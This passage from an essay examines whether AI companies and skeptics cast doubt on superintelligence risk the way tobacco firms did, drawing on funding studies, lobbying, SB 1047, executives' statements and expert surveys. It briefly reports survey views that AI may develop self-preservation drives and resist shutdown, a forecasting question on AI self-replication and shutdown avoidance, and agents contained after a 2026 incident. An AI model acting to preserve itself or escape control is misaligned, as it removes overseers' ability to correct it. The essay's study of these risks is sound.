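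Casper and colleagues have a better case against the article by the seventeen researchers. They report that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had helped found companies that regulation might affect. A note later added to the article acknowledges that several authors had unlisted affiliations but doesn't identify those affiliations. Readers of a political argument should know about such ties, but the omission doesn't show that anyone wrote insincerely. The researchers also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, which would be strange requests from people who wanted to keep the public uninformed. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp, and they thank two of the article's authors for helpful discussions.

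The main argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require companies to register their largest models, assess the risks and report accidents, because otherwise the ignorance will continue.

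They answer the objection that such rules would burden developers by saying that the major companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. If the information led to stricter laws later, they argue, it would do so only by persuading legislators, which is what evidence is for. They are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible," since it may be significant for a small company without a legal department. But their distinction gives us a rough test of sincerity. We should be suspicious of people who say they are waiting for evidence but oppose every rule that would produce some.

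### Could, does and insincere

Baum, Yampolskiy, and Casper and his co-authors offer several kinds of evidence, which support different accusations. The possible accusations are that somebody could exploit doubt about AI, that somebody is doing so, and that the doubters don't believe what they say.

| Evidence | Could somebody exploit the doubt? | Is somebody exploiting it? | Is the doubt insincere? |
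|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation would cost AI companies money | Yes | Doesn't show it | Doesn't show it |
| Many independent scientists are skeptics | Yes | Doesn't show it | Suggests that much of it is sincere |
| Bentley warns that hype will bring regulation and another AI winter | Yes | Some sign of a political purpose | Doesn't show it |
| Researchers leave out their company ties | Yes | A reason to look more closely | Doesn't show it |
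| A company pays for material that casts doubt on the danger | Yes | Yes | Doesn't show it |
| A company's private records contradict its public doubts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Baum's 2018 evidence reached only the third row. It supports his conclusion that the potential exists, but not a much stronger one. Yampolskiy's claim of an unquestionable conflict mostly belongs in the first row. Establishing that a company is insincere would require the kind of document that exposed the tobacco companies.

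Such documents may never exist. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice against letting engineers put hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show a jury what they wrote. They also cite a case that Ford lost after discussing risks in its own documents. Mandatory risk assessments would make it harder for companies to avoid leaving a record, and investigators could then compare what a company told regulators with what it told the public.

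### What did Baum recommend?

Some of Baum's remedies are for the skeptics themselves. Those who only want to understand the subject may not want their doubts used politically, and can decline to speak where that is likely. He also wants researchers to work toward a consensus and publicize it, and he wants people to talk to the AI companies before the companies start to politicize doubt habitually. Finally, he asks the whole AI community not to insist on proof of catastrophe before acting, since the proof might come too late.

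A companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, deals with false claims from any source. Baum emphasizes prevention because misinformation is hard to correct once people have absorbed it. In one kind of experiment, people who read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, and then learned there had been none, acknowledged the correction but still blamed the chemicals.

His suggestions for prevention borrow from other disputes:

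- **Educate prominent people.** Climate scientists have held briefings for television weather forecasters, who know a related subject and have large audiences. Computer scientists who work on narrow AI are in a similar position.
- **Make errors costly.** Researchers sent some American state legislators letters about the harm that a bad fact-check could do them, and those legislators then made fewer false statements. Baum proposes spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI."
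- **Organize employees.** Protests by Google's staff helped to end the company's work on a military AI project in 2018.
- **Go to court.** The American government's case against the tobacco companies took ten years from the lawsuit to the appeal ruling, so he doubts that this would be fast enough.

For people who already believe something false, Baum recommends detailed refutations and messages that don't threaten their self-respect. An AI researcher, for example, may be more willing to listen to a warning that begins by acknowledging the value of AI research. Similarly, Baum says that people who have devoted their careers to preventing a catastrophe may not want to hear that it won't happen, so a skeptic should first agree that catastrophes are worth preventing.

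He also recommends "inoculation," which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it and perhaps explaining why others spread it. His example is again Pinker's statement about AGI projects, together with Torres's theory of Pinker's motives. A list of the projects would be enough to correct the statement, and adding Torres's undocumented theory would risk spreading misinformation.

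Baum's definition of misinformation causes a larger problem, because it includes claims that people only later find to be false. By this definition, one side in every unresolved dispute about superintelligence is spreading misinformation, and nobody yet knows which. Baum recognizes this and says the unresolved claims need more careful analysis than Pinker's. A critic who turns out to be wrong does little damage by explaining the evidence, but can silence somebody who was right by attacking their reputation. In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted to explain to the public how unlikely an intelligence explosion was. If its members had also attacked the reputations of people who disagreed, their targets would have included people like Baum.

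## Has industry run such a campaign about AI?

When Baum looked for such a campaign in 2018, AI companies had little to campaign against. Governments have since begun to write laws for them, and the companies have spent heavily to shape or stop those laws. Most of their arguments are about the cost of regulation. Doubt about superintelligence appears mainly in the remarks of a few prominent people and in one fight over a California bill.

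Objections to an AI law are easily confused with arguments that superintelligence is not dangerous. A doubt campaign has to cast doubt on the danger itself, for example by saying there is no sign that such machines would be dangerous. A lobbyist who says that a law would drive engineers out of California is objecting to the law, and might still fear superintelligence.

### Who pays the researchers?

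The tobacco companies began by paying scientists, so research funding is a natural place to start. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published records of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They looked separately at professors who worked on AI, and at those who had published at least one paper on its ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

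| Professors | Number | Funding sources known | Funded by a listed company | Share of those known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories (97 percent) had some financial tie to the companies. That share is probably too high, because a single mention of an internship is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a full record. If none of the 16 researchers with unknown histories had a tie, the figure would be 65 percent.

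The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than other AI researchers. This suggests that the companies were paying for AI research in general rather than singling out the people who study its harms. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money affects which questions researchers ask, whatever the donor intends, and that it has encouraged researchers to treat fairness as a mathematical problem for engineers to solve. They don't claim that the companies meant to distort anything, but they do cite more direct interference. According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and a former employee in its policy department described using a professor to influence policy.

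Industry funding is also associated with influence within the field. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded AI papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. This may simply be because the companies choose researchers well or offer them better computers.

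The most thorough later study is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. Of these, 49 percent had an author with a tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough for the journal's rules to cover it. Readers could have learned of a tie from the published article in only 20 percent of cases. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with such a tie, and none disclosed it.

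Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to blame their users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that the money caused the pattern.

These studies show that technology companies could influence research on superintelligence, but none of them examined that research or found a company paying for doubt about superintelligence. A study of that research would have to look inside the companies, because they employ many of the people who work on the problem. In their earlier paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that these employees generally need permission to publish. A company can therefore release its reassuring results and withhold the others without funding outside skeptics.

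### 249 instances of influence

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern. Talking to legislators is not capture in itself. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call industry participation an important part of policymaking but say it can lead to capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue how this happens with AI. Seven experts met every week for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 75 were Reuters articles from around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared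 in a private forum. In a short summary of the study, Birhane and colleagues wrongly describe all 100 as coming from around the four events.

Two people coded each article independently, marking every mechanism they saw and copying out the passage that supported it. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The procedure is reasonable, but the low initial agreement shows that the categories leave a lot to judgment.

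The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. The most common categories were influence on public discussion and evasion of the law. The second includes disregarding existing laws (17 percent) and misinterpreting them (14 percent), typically laws on copyright, privacy, competition or labor. A company that copies books without permission may be breaking the law, but it isn't casting doubt on superintelligence or campaigning against a new rule.

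Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Researchers who worry about capture presumably share articles about lobbying with each other, while a Reuters report on a summit may not mention it. The study is therefore a good guide to the methods companies use but a poor guide to how often they use them. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

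Only one of the 27 mechanisms, "undermining risks/harms", is directly about doubt. It covers every harm from AI, so a company that plays down bias in a hiring program counts the same as one that plays down the risk of extinction. Another mechanism, "hyping technologies", is nearly the opposite of skepticism, because it means claiming that AI can do more than anyone has shown.

In 49 of the articles, Birhane and colleagues found arguments by companies and officials that served to justify capture, and they sorted these arguments into 11 groups. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of all articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15 percent), appeals to the national interest, and appeals to competitiveness (12 percent). Other arguments were that the rules were inconsistent, that legislators misunderstood the technology, or that the industry could regulate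 itself.

None of the 11 groups consists of claims that the danger is unreal. The closest is "First innovation, then regulation", the argument that AI needs rules but governments should wait until the technology matures. Like Ng's argument, it is about timing, but someone could make it about privacy law without having thought about superintelligence.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, also found much the same emphasis in Congress. The study analyzed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used their accounts of AI's effects to support particular kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

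Companies have also worked through other groups, as tobacco and oil companies did. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying. It says that technology companies used covert groups and experts they had funded, as well as direct pressure, to weaken safety obligations in Europe. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral. These are good reasons to distrust some of the advice European legislators received. But companies that try to weaken an obligation are opposing a rule, and this becomes a doubt campaign only if the experts they hire also dispute the harm.

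### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a better place to look for doubt because it was about catastrophe. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow plans for preventing mass casualties and similar disasters, and to be able to shut the models down. Opponents could argue that the bill was a bad way to prevent such disasters, or that the disasters were not a serious possibility.

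OpenAI opposed a state law on grounds other than skepticism about superintelligence. It argued that the law would slow progress and encourage engineers to leave California, and that such rules should come from the federal government.

Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress opposed the bill in a letter to Newsom. Casper and colleagues quote a passage saying there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill described. The members also worried about American competitiveness. They allowed that the risks might justify precautions, but said the current evidence suggested otherwise. These legislators expressed doubt about catastrophic risk from advanced AI to stop a bill. Their doubt may have been an honest reading of the evidence in 2024, and the letter doesn't show that any company was behind it.

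Martin Casado's essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* comes closer to what Baum feared. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that discussion of the added risks of AI was still "very much based on research questions and hypotheticals", and that the government should keep the existing rules until it understood those risks. This looks like what Baum calls risk-profit politicized skepticism, because a member of a firm with money at stake publicly cast doubt on a danger to prevent regulation. But Casado signed the essay and openly argued against new rules, and any reader could find out where he worked. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that the tobacco companies, by contrast, advertised their research committee as a service to public health, and that their real motive for funding it stayed hidden until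 litigation exposed it.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X in 2024 that efforts to regulate AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk, which he blamed on a few "delusional think-tanks". Meta opposed SB 1047, so his doubts suited his employer. A company that employs a famous skeptic can benefit from his views without running a campaign, simply by letting him talk. But LeCun had held these doubts for years, and he kept them after he left Meta to start his own AI company. He still has that company to protect, so this doesn't settle whether commercial interest shaped his views.

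Newsom's veto is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues quote his statement that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But in the same message he agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objection that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, suggests that he did not think the danger was imaginary.

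The most heated factual dispute was about what the bill required. Some opponents said it could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener called this false. An early version required developers to make certain statements under penalty of perjury, which would have punished deliberate lies but not failures of foresight. The legislature later removed that provision. Opponents also said that developers who gave their models away would have to be able to switch off every copy. An amendment made clear that the shutdown requirement covered only models still under the developer's control. Misleading people about a bill is a bad way to argue, but these claims did not express doubt about superintelligence.

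### Election money and lobbying

The industry's largest known political spending came later. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Meta set up its own super PACs. Birhane and colleagues treat these efforts as a single committee and describe its aim as promoting "industry-friendly policies" and putting AI companies in a good light.

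Some AI money also supports the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Leading the Future alone had at least five times that amount. These figures date from well before the November 2026 midterm elections, so they are not final totals.

Leading the Future argued mainly for one national set of rules instead of different laws in each state, and for keeping America ahead of China. Neither argument against regulation relies on skepticism about superintelligence. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state safety law for large AI models and was running for Congress. Some of the ads against him attacked his earlier work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Those ads did not address whether superintelligence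 is dangerous, or even reveal that the people paying for them cared about AI.

Some of the advertising is ordinary public relations. Birhane and colleagues mention a multimillion-dollar campaign in which Meta portrayed data centers as a boon to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. The campaign may have been one-sided about the effect on those towns, but it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

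Lobbying totals are even less informative. American lobbyists have to report who hired them, how much they received, and which bills and subjects they worked on, but not what they said. A company that pays a lobbyist to demand strict safety tests looks the same in the records as one that pays a lobbyist to call the danger science fiction. Groups such as Public Citizen, which counts the lobbyists working on AI, can show that interest in the subject is growing. To show that lobbyists expressed doubt about the danger, a researcher would need their letters, briefing papers or emails.

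### What executives and officials say

Public statements at least have words to examine. The four below are among the best known from 2025 and early 2026.

| Speaker | Occasion | Claim | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice president | AI summit in Paris, February 2025 | Worrying about safety won't win the AI future, and too much regulation could kill the industry | Opposition to rules on other grounds |
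| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Open letter, July 2025 | Superintelligence is now in sight and will raise new safety concerns | Neither |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Post on X, August 2025 | "Doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI have turned out wrong | Doubt about superintelligence |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Podcast interview, January 2026 | A godlike AI is extremely far off, and talk of doom is doing damage | Doubt about superintelligence, and opposition to rules |

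Zuckerberg's letter is the most surprising, because Baum counted him among the skeptics in 2018, and in 2017 he had called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible. By 2025 he was spending enormous sums on a laboratory devoted to superintelligence. A company can't easily tell legislators that nobody can build superintelligence while telling investors that it is about to do so. If Meta wanted to spread doubt, it would have to say that its superintelligence would be safe, and the letter did not go that far.

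Huang is freer to express doubt about superintelligence, because Nvidia sells chips to everyone and doesn't have to promise superintelligence to anybody. He also has among the most to lose from a slowdown. He thinks AI companies should not ask governments for more regulation, and he suspects the motives of those that do. As in the earlier example of the executive and the expert, his reassurance is weak evidence that we are safe, though it may be sincere. Many researchers who own no Nvidia shares also expect superintelligence to take a long time.

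Vance and Sacks spoke for the government, although Sacks was a technology investor before he joined it. Birhane and colleagues have a category for officials who repeat the industry's positions, and they found that these officials appealed to competitiveness more than to any other argument. Vance's speech fits that pattern, as does the order President Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. The administration's main complaint was that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules, a complaint that could also apply to laws on chatbots for children.

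Some officials doubted other harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, who later joined the State Department, calling efforts against AI discrimination a solution to a problem that "really doesn't exist". His remark casts doubt on a harm and serves to prevent regulation, so it resembles the tobacco industry's argument more closely than Vance's speech does. But discrimination is the kind of harm Crawford worries about, so a study that counted only doubts about superintelligence would miss the remark.

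### Pressure on critics

The best-known case of a technology company acting against a researcher is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru in 2020. She co-led its AI ethics team and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including bias and heavy energy use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her after she refused to retract it, while Google said she had resigned. The dispute was about present harms, and Gebru is herself a prominent critic of talk about superintelligence, which she considers a distraction.

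A more recent case involves people who do worry about catastrophe. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small organization that had backed SB 1047 and was supporting a later California bill on AI safety. OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing at the time, said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. Legally demanding an advocacy group's private messages goes well beyond asking who funds it, which is a fair question. But OpenAI was not disputing what Encode said about the danger, so the case is an example of hardball politics rather than a campaign to spread doubt.

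### Have any private records come out?

The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies came from their internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that no lawsuit had made the technology companies' files public in the same way, which is one reason they did not accuse those companies of acting deliberately. Some internal records have since become public.

The most damaging disclosures are about children. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, showed that the company had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Later, four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about children using its virtual-reality products. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions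 would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegations are true, one of the companies now trying to build superintelligence has already hidden evidence about another product. That would make it more plausible that Meta would hide evidence again, but it would not be evidence that it has done so.

No such document about superintelligence appears to have come out. The documents that have come out suggest that people inside the companies fear it, and many of them say so openly. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails from 2017 in which its founders discussed how to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". The emails match what the founders were saying in public.

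The nearest thing to a contradiction is that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not mention extinction when asked about his fears in May 2023, at the first of the Senate hearings that Leach studied. In 2015 he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal read this out to him at the hearing and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, but he still did not mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the public statement about the risk of extinction. He would not have signed it if he were hiding his fears from the public, though he may have preferred not to dwell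 on them in front of people who could regulate him.

At the last of those hearings, in September 2024, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that many outsiders took talk of AGI for marketing. Many people inside the leading companies, she said, thought they might build it within 10 or 20 years, and that the worst outcome could be human extinction. An investigator would want this kind of testimony to Congress about private beliefs, but it does not show that anyone lied, because the companies had not denied holding those beliefs.

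Investigators rely on what insiders are free to tell them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists reported it. While former employees were under that threat, their silence was very weak evidence that they had nothing to reveal.

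## Is there an expert consensus on AI risk for skeptics to deny?

Yampolskiy's charge of AI risk denial makes sense only if there is a scientific consensus to deny. Scientists eventually reached one on smoking, and it mattered because they had collected data that could have proved them wrong. It would have been fair to doubt them if they had agreed only because they had all read the same book.

A claim of consensus also has to specify what people agree on. Yampolskiy finds a broad consensus, in the AI safety community "and beyond it", that AI risks deserve enough resources to make AI safe as well as capable. He cites open letters that thousands of practitioners signed, and coalitions that companies have formed. But he then quotes a definition of skepticism that implies a much stronger consensus. By that definition, skeptics doubt what the safety community believes about superintelligence,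 including how likely the dangers are and how bad they would be. The letters don't establish agreement on those beliefs. One of them is about autonomous weapons, and a person could sign it while believing that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

### What AI researchers say when asked

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

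The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also pooled answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of those people, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

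So most respondents think AI will probably not destroy or permanently subdue humanity, but about half put the chance at 10 percent or more. They also disagree widely: *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The numbers are rough even as measures of what each person believes. In 2023 some respondents answered a narrower question, about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median answer should have been lower than for the general question. Instead it was 10 percent, twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but it seems that many researchers had no settled estimate and made one up on the spot. Wording affects their predicted dates even more.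 In the latest survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that every respondent who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. Across four wordings, the median answer was always 5 or 10 percent. She is right that the typical respondent did not rate the risk as negligible under any wording. The wording changed the median by up to a factor of two, which matters little when deciding whether to ignore the risk or study it.

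### The people who didn't answer

The low response rate is a bigger problem. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), one reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the previous survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. Another replied that if the survey found 40 percent of researchers concerned, the true figure might be 30 or 50 percent.

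We can work out how different the silent researchers would have to be. With a 10 percent response rate, if a share *x* of those who didn't reply would have put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited is

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × *x*.

The total would fall to 30 percent if *x* were about 28 percent, a little over half the rate among respondents. This is quite possible, since people are more likely to answer surveys on subjects they care about. It is hard to believe that no nonrespondents held this view, which would make the total only 5 percent.

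AI Impacts looked for such differences in 2023. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about groups the organizers could identify in advance, but they could not tell how worried the nonrespondents were. According to the FAQ, 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit when the questions turned to extinction.

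Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to the 2023 survey, including its links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. These links are a good reason to check the methods, but they can't explain why hundreds of researchers outside the movement chose the numbers they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The latest survey also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

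Another large survey seems to contradict these results. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of answers to an open question about what worries researchers. The team sorted the answers by hand, and the person who did most of the sorting found the concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main concern.

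But a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still name something else as their main worry. When AI Impacts respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 percent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Together, the two surveys suggest that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously but don't think about it very often.

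### Does ignorance explain the doubt?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts differ in their estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

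He describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The correlations among these beliefs don't show that experts divide into two camps. The average answers to several of these statements were close to neutral, so many respondents may be somewhere in between.

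The most widely shared view was that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Field gives the share who agreed as 78 percent in his abstract and 77 percent in his results. But 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two shares total more than 100 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They think colleagues should be concerned about a risk that other people exaggerate, which is a coherent and skeptical opinion.

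Field found that the least concerned people knew the least about AI safety. Only 21 percent of respondents knew Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

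Yampolskiy would agree, but the correlation doesn't show this. People who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think it is nonsense. Believers in astrology also know more astrological terms than skeptics do, but that doesn't mean learning the terms would persuade the skeptics.

Working in AI safety could also lead people both to worry about AI risk and to learn the field's terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. There were probably only seven of them, since all nine average ratings that Field reports for the group are, after rounding, multiples of one-seventh. Those averages also imply that none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to a little over 20 percent.

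The link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Someone could also use Field's method against the worried, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. And people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most of them were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

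Field did run one test that could separate cause from correlation, randomly assigning participants to read one of four short passages. One was by Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance caused the doubt, reading Russell should have reduced it. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. This result doesn't support the theory that ignorance causes doubt, but the test was too weak to refute it, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage, and they read for only five minutes.

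### When skeptics heard the arguments

A better way to find out whether informed people can remain skeptical is to inform some skeptics thoroughly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants included a concerned group, all specialists in subjects related to AI risk, and a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, debated each other's arguments, and made forecasts.

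The two groups hardly converged over two months of discussion. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. A clear yes might move the skeptics further. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this question, though OpenAI contained the agents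 once it found out.

Disagreements about the near future explained little of the gap, and both groups expected very capable AI before 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterward. The skeptics thought enormous changes usually take longer than people expect, that society would respond to problems as they appeared, and that killing everyone on Earth would be very difficult. They also wanted stronger evidence for such an extraordinary claim. The concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than ourselves was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on people who call it safe.

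The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population and very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the experiment can't measure how common either view is. But it does show that some skeptics, whom Yampolskiy's list leaves out, remain unconvinced after spending weeks on the best arguments for AI risk and discussing them with specialists.

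### Whose agreement counts?

Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections includes "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried", which he files under bias. He answers that it misrepresents what researchers think, and that scientists don't settle facts by voting. The point about voting is true, but it applies equally to open letters. If thousands of AI practitioners provide evidence by signing a letter about safety, they also provide evidence by saying that they aren't worried. And if most AI researchers are "wrong experts" because they have never studied safety, their signatures can't extend the consensus beyond the safety community.

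He could be consistent if he counted only safety researchers. He compares them to cancer doctors, whom we trust about cancer more than we trust lawyers or business executives. The comparison is fair in one respect, because someone who has thought about a subject for years has probably considered objections that a newcomer would miss.

However, people choose to work on AI safety largely because they already believe that AI is dangerous. The philosophy of religion has the same problem. In a 2009 survey, about 72 percent of its specialists accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with about 15 percent of philosophers in general. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them went into the field because they were religious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if most of them had started out as atheists.

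Cancer doctors are self-selected too, but other people can check their results by counting how many patients recover or die. Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction against outcomes. Outsiders can repeat safety researchers' experiments on existing models, so those findings deserve more trust than the researchers' estimates of what a superintelligence would do.

The choice of experts can greatly change the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people with knowledge of, or experience in, "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence." As a group, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though a catastrophe in this study need not threaten humanity's survival. These are sensible people to ask how AI might do harm, but people who think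 the harms are minor are less likely to take up such work.

Self-selection can be even stronger among people at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

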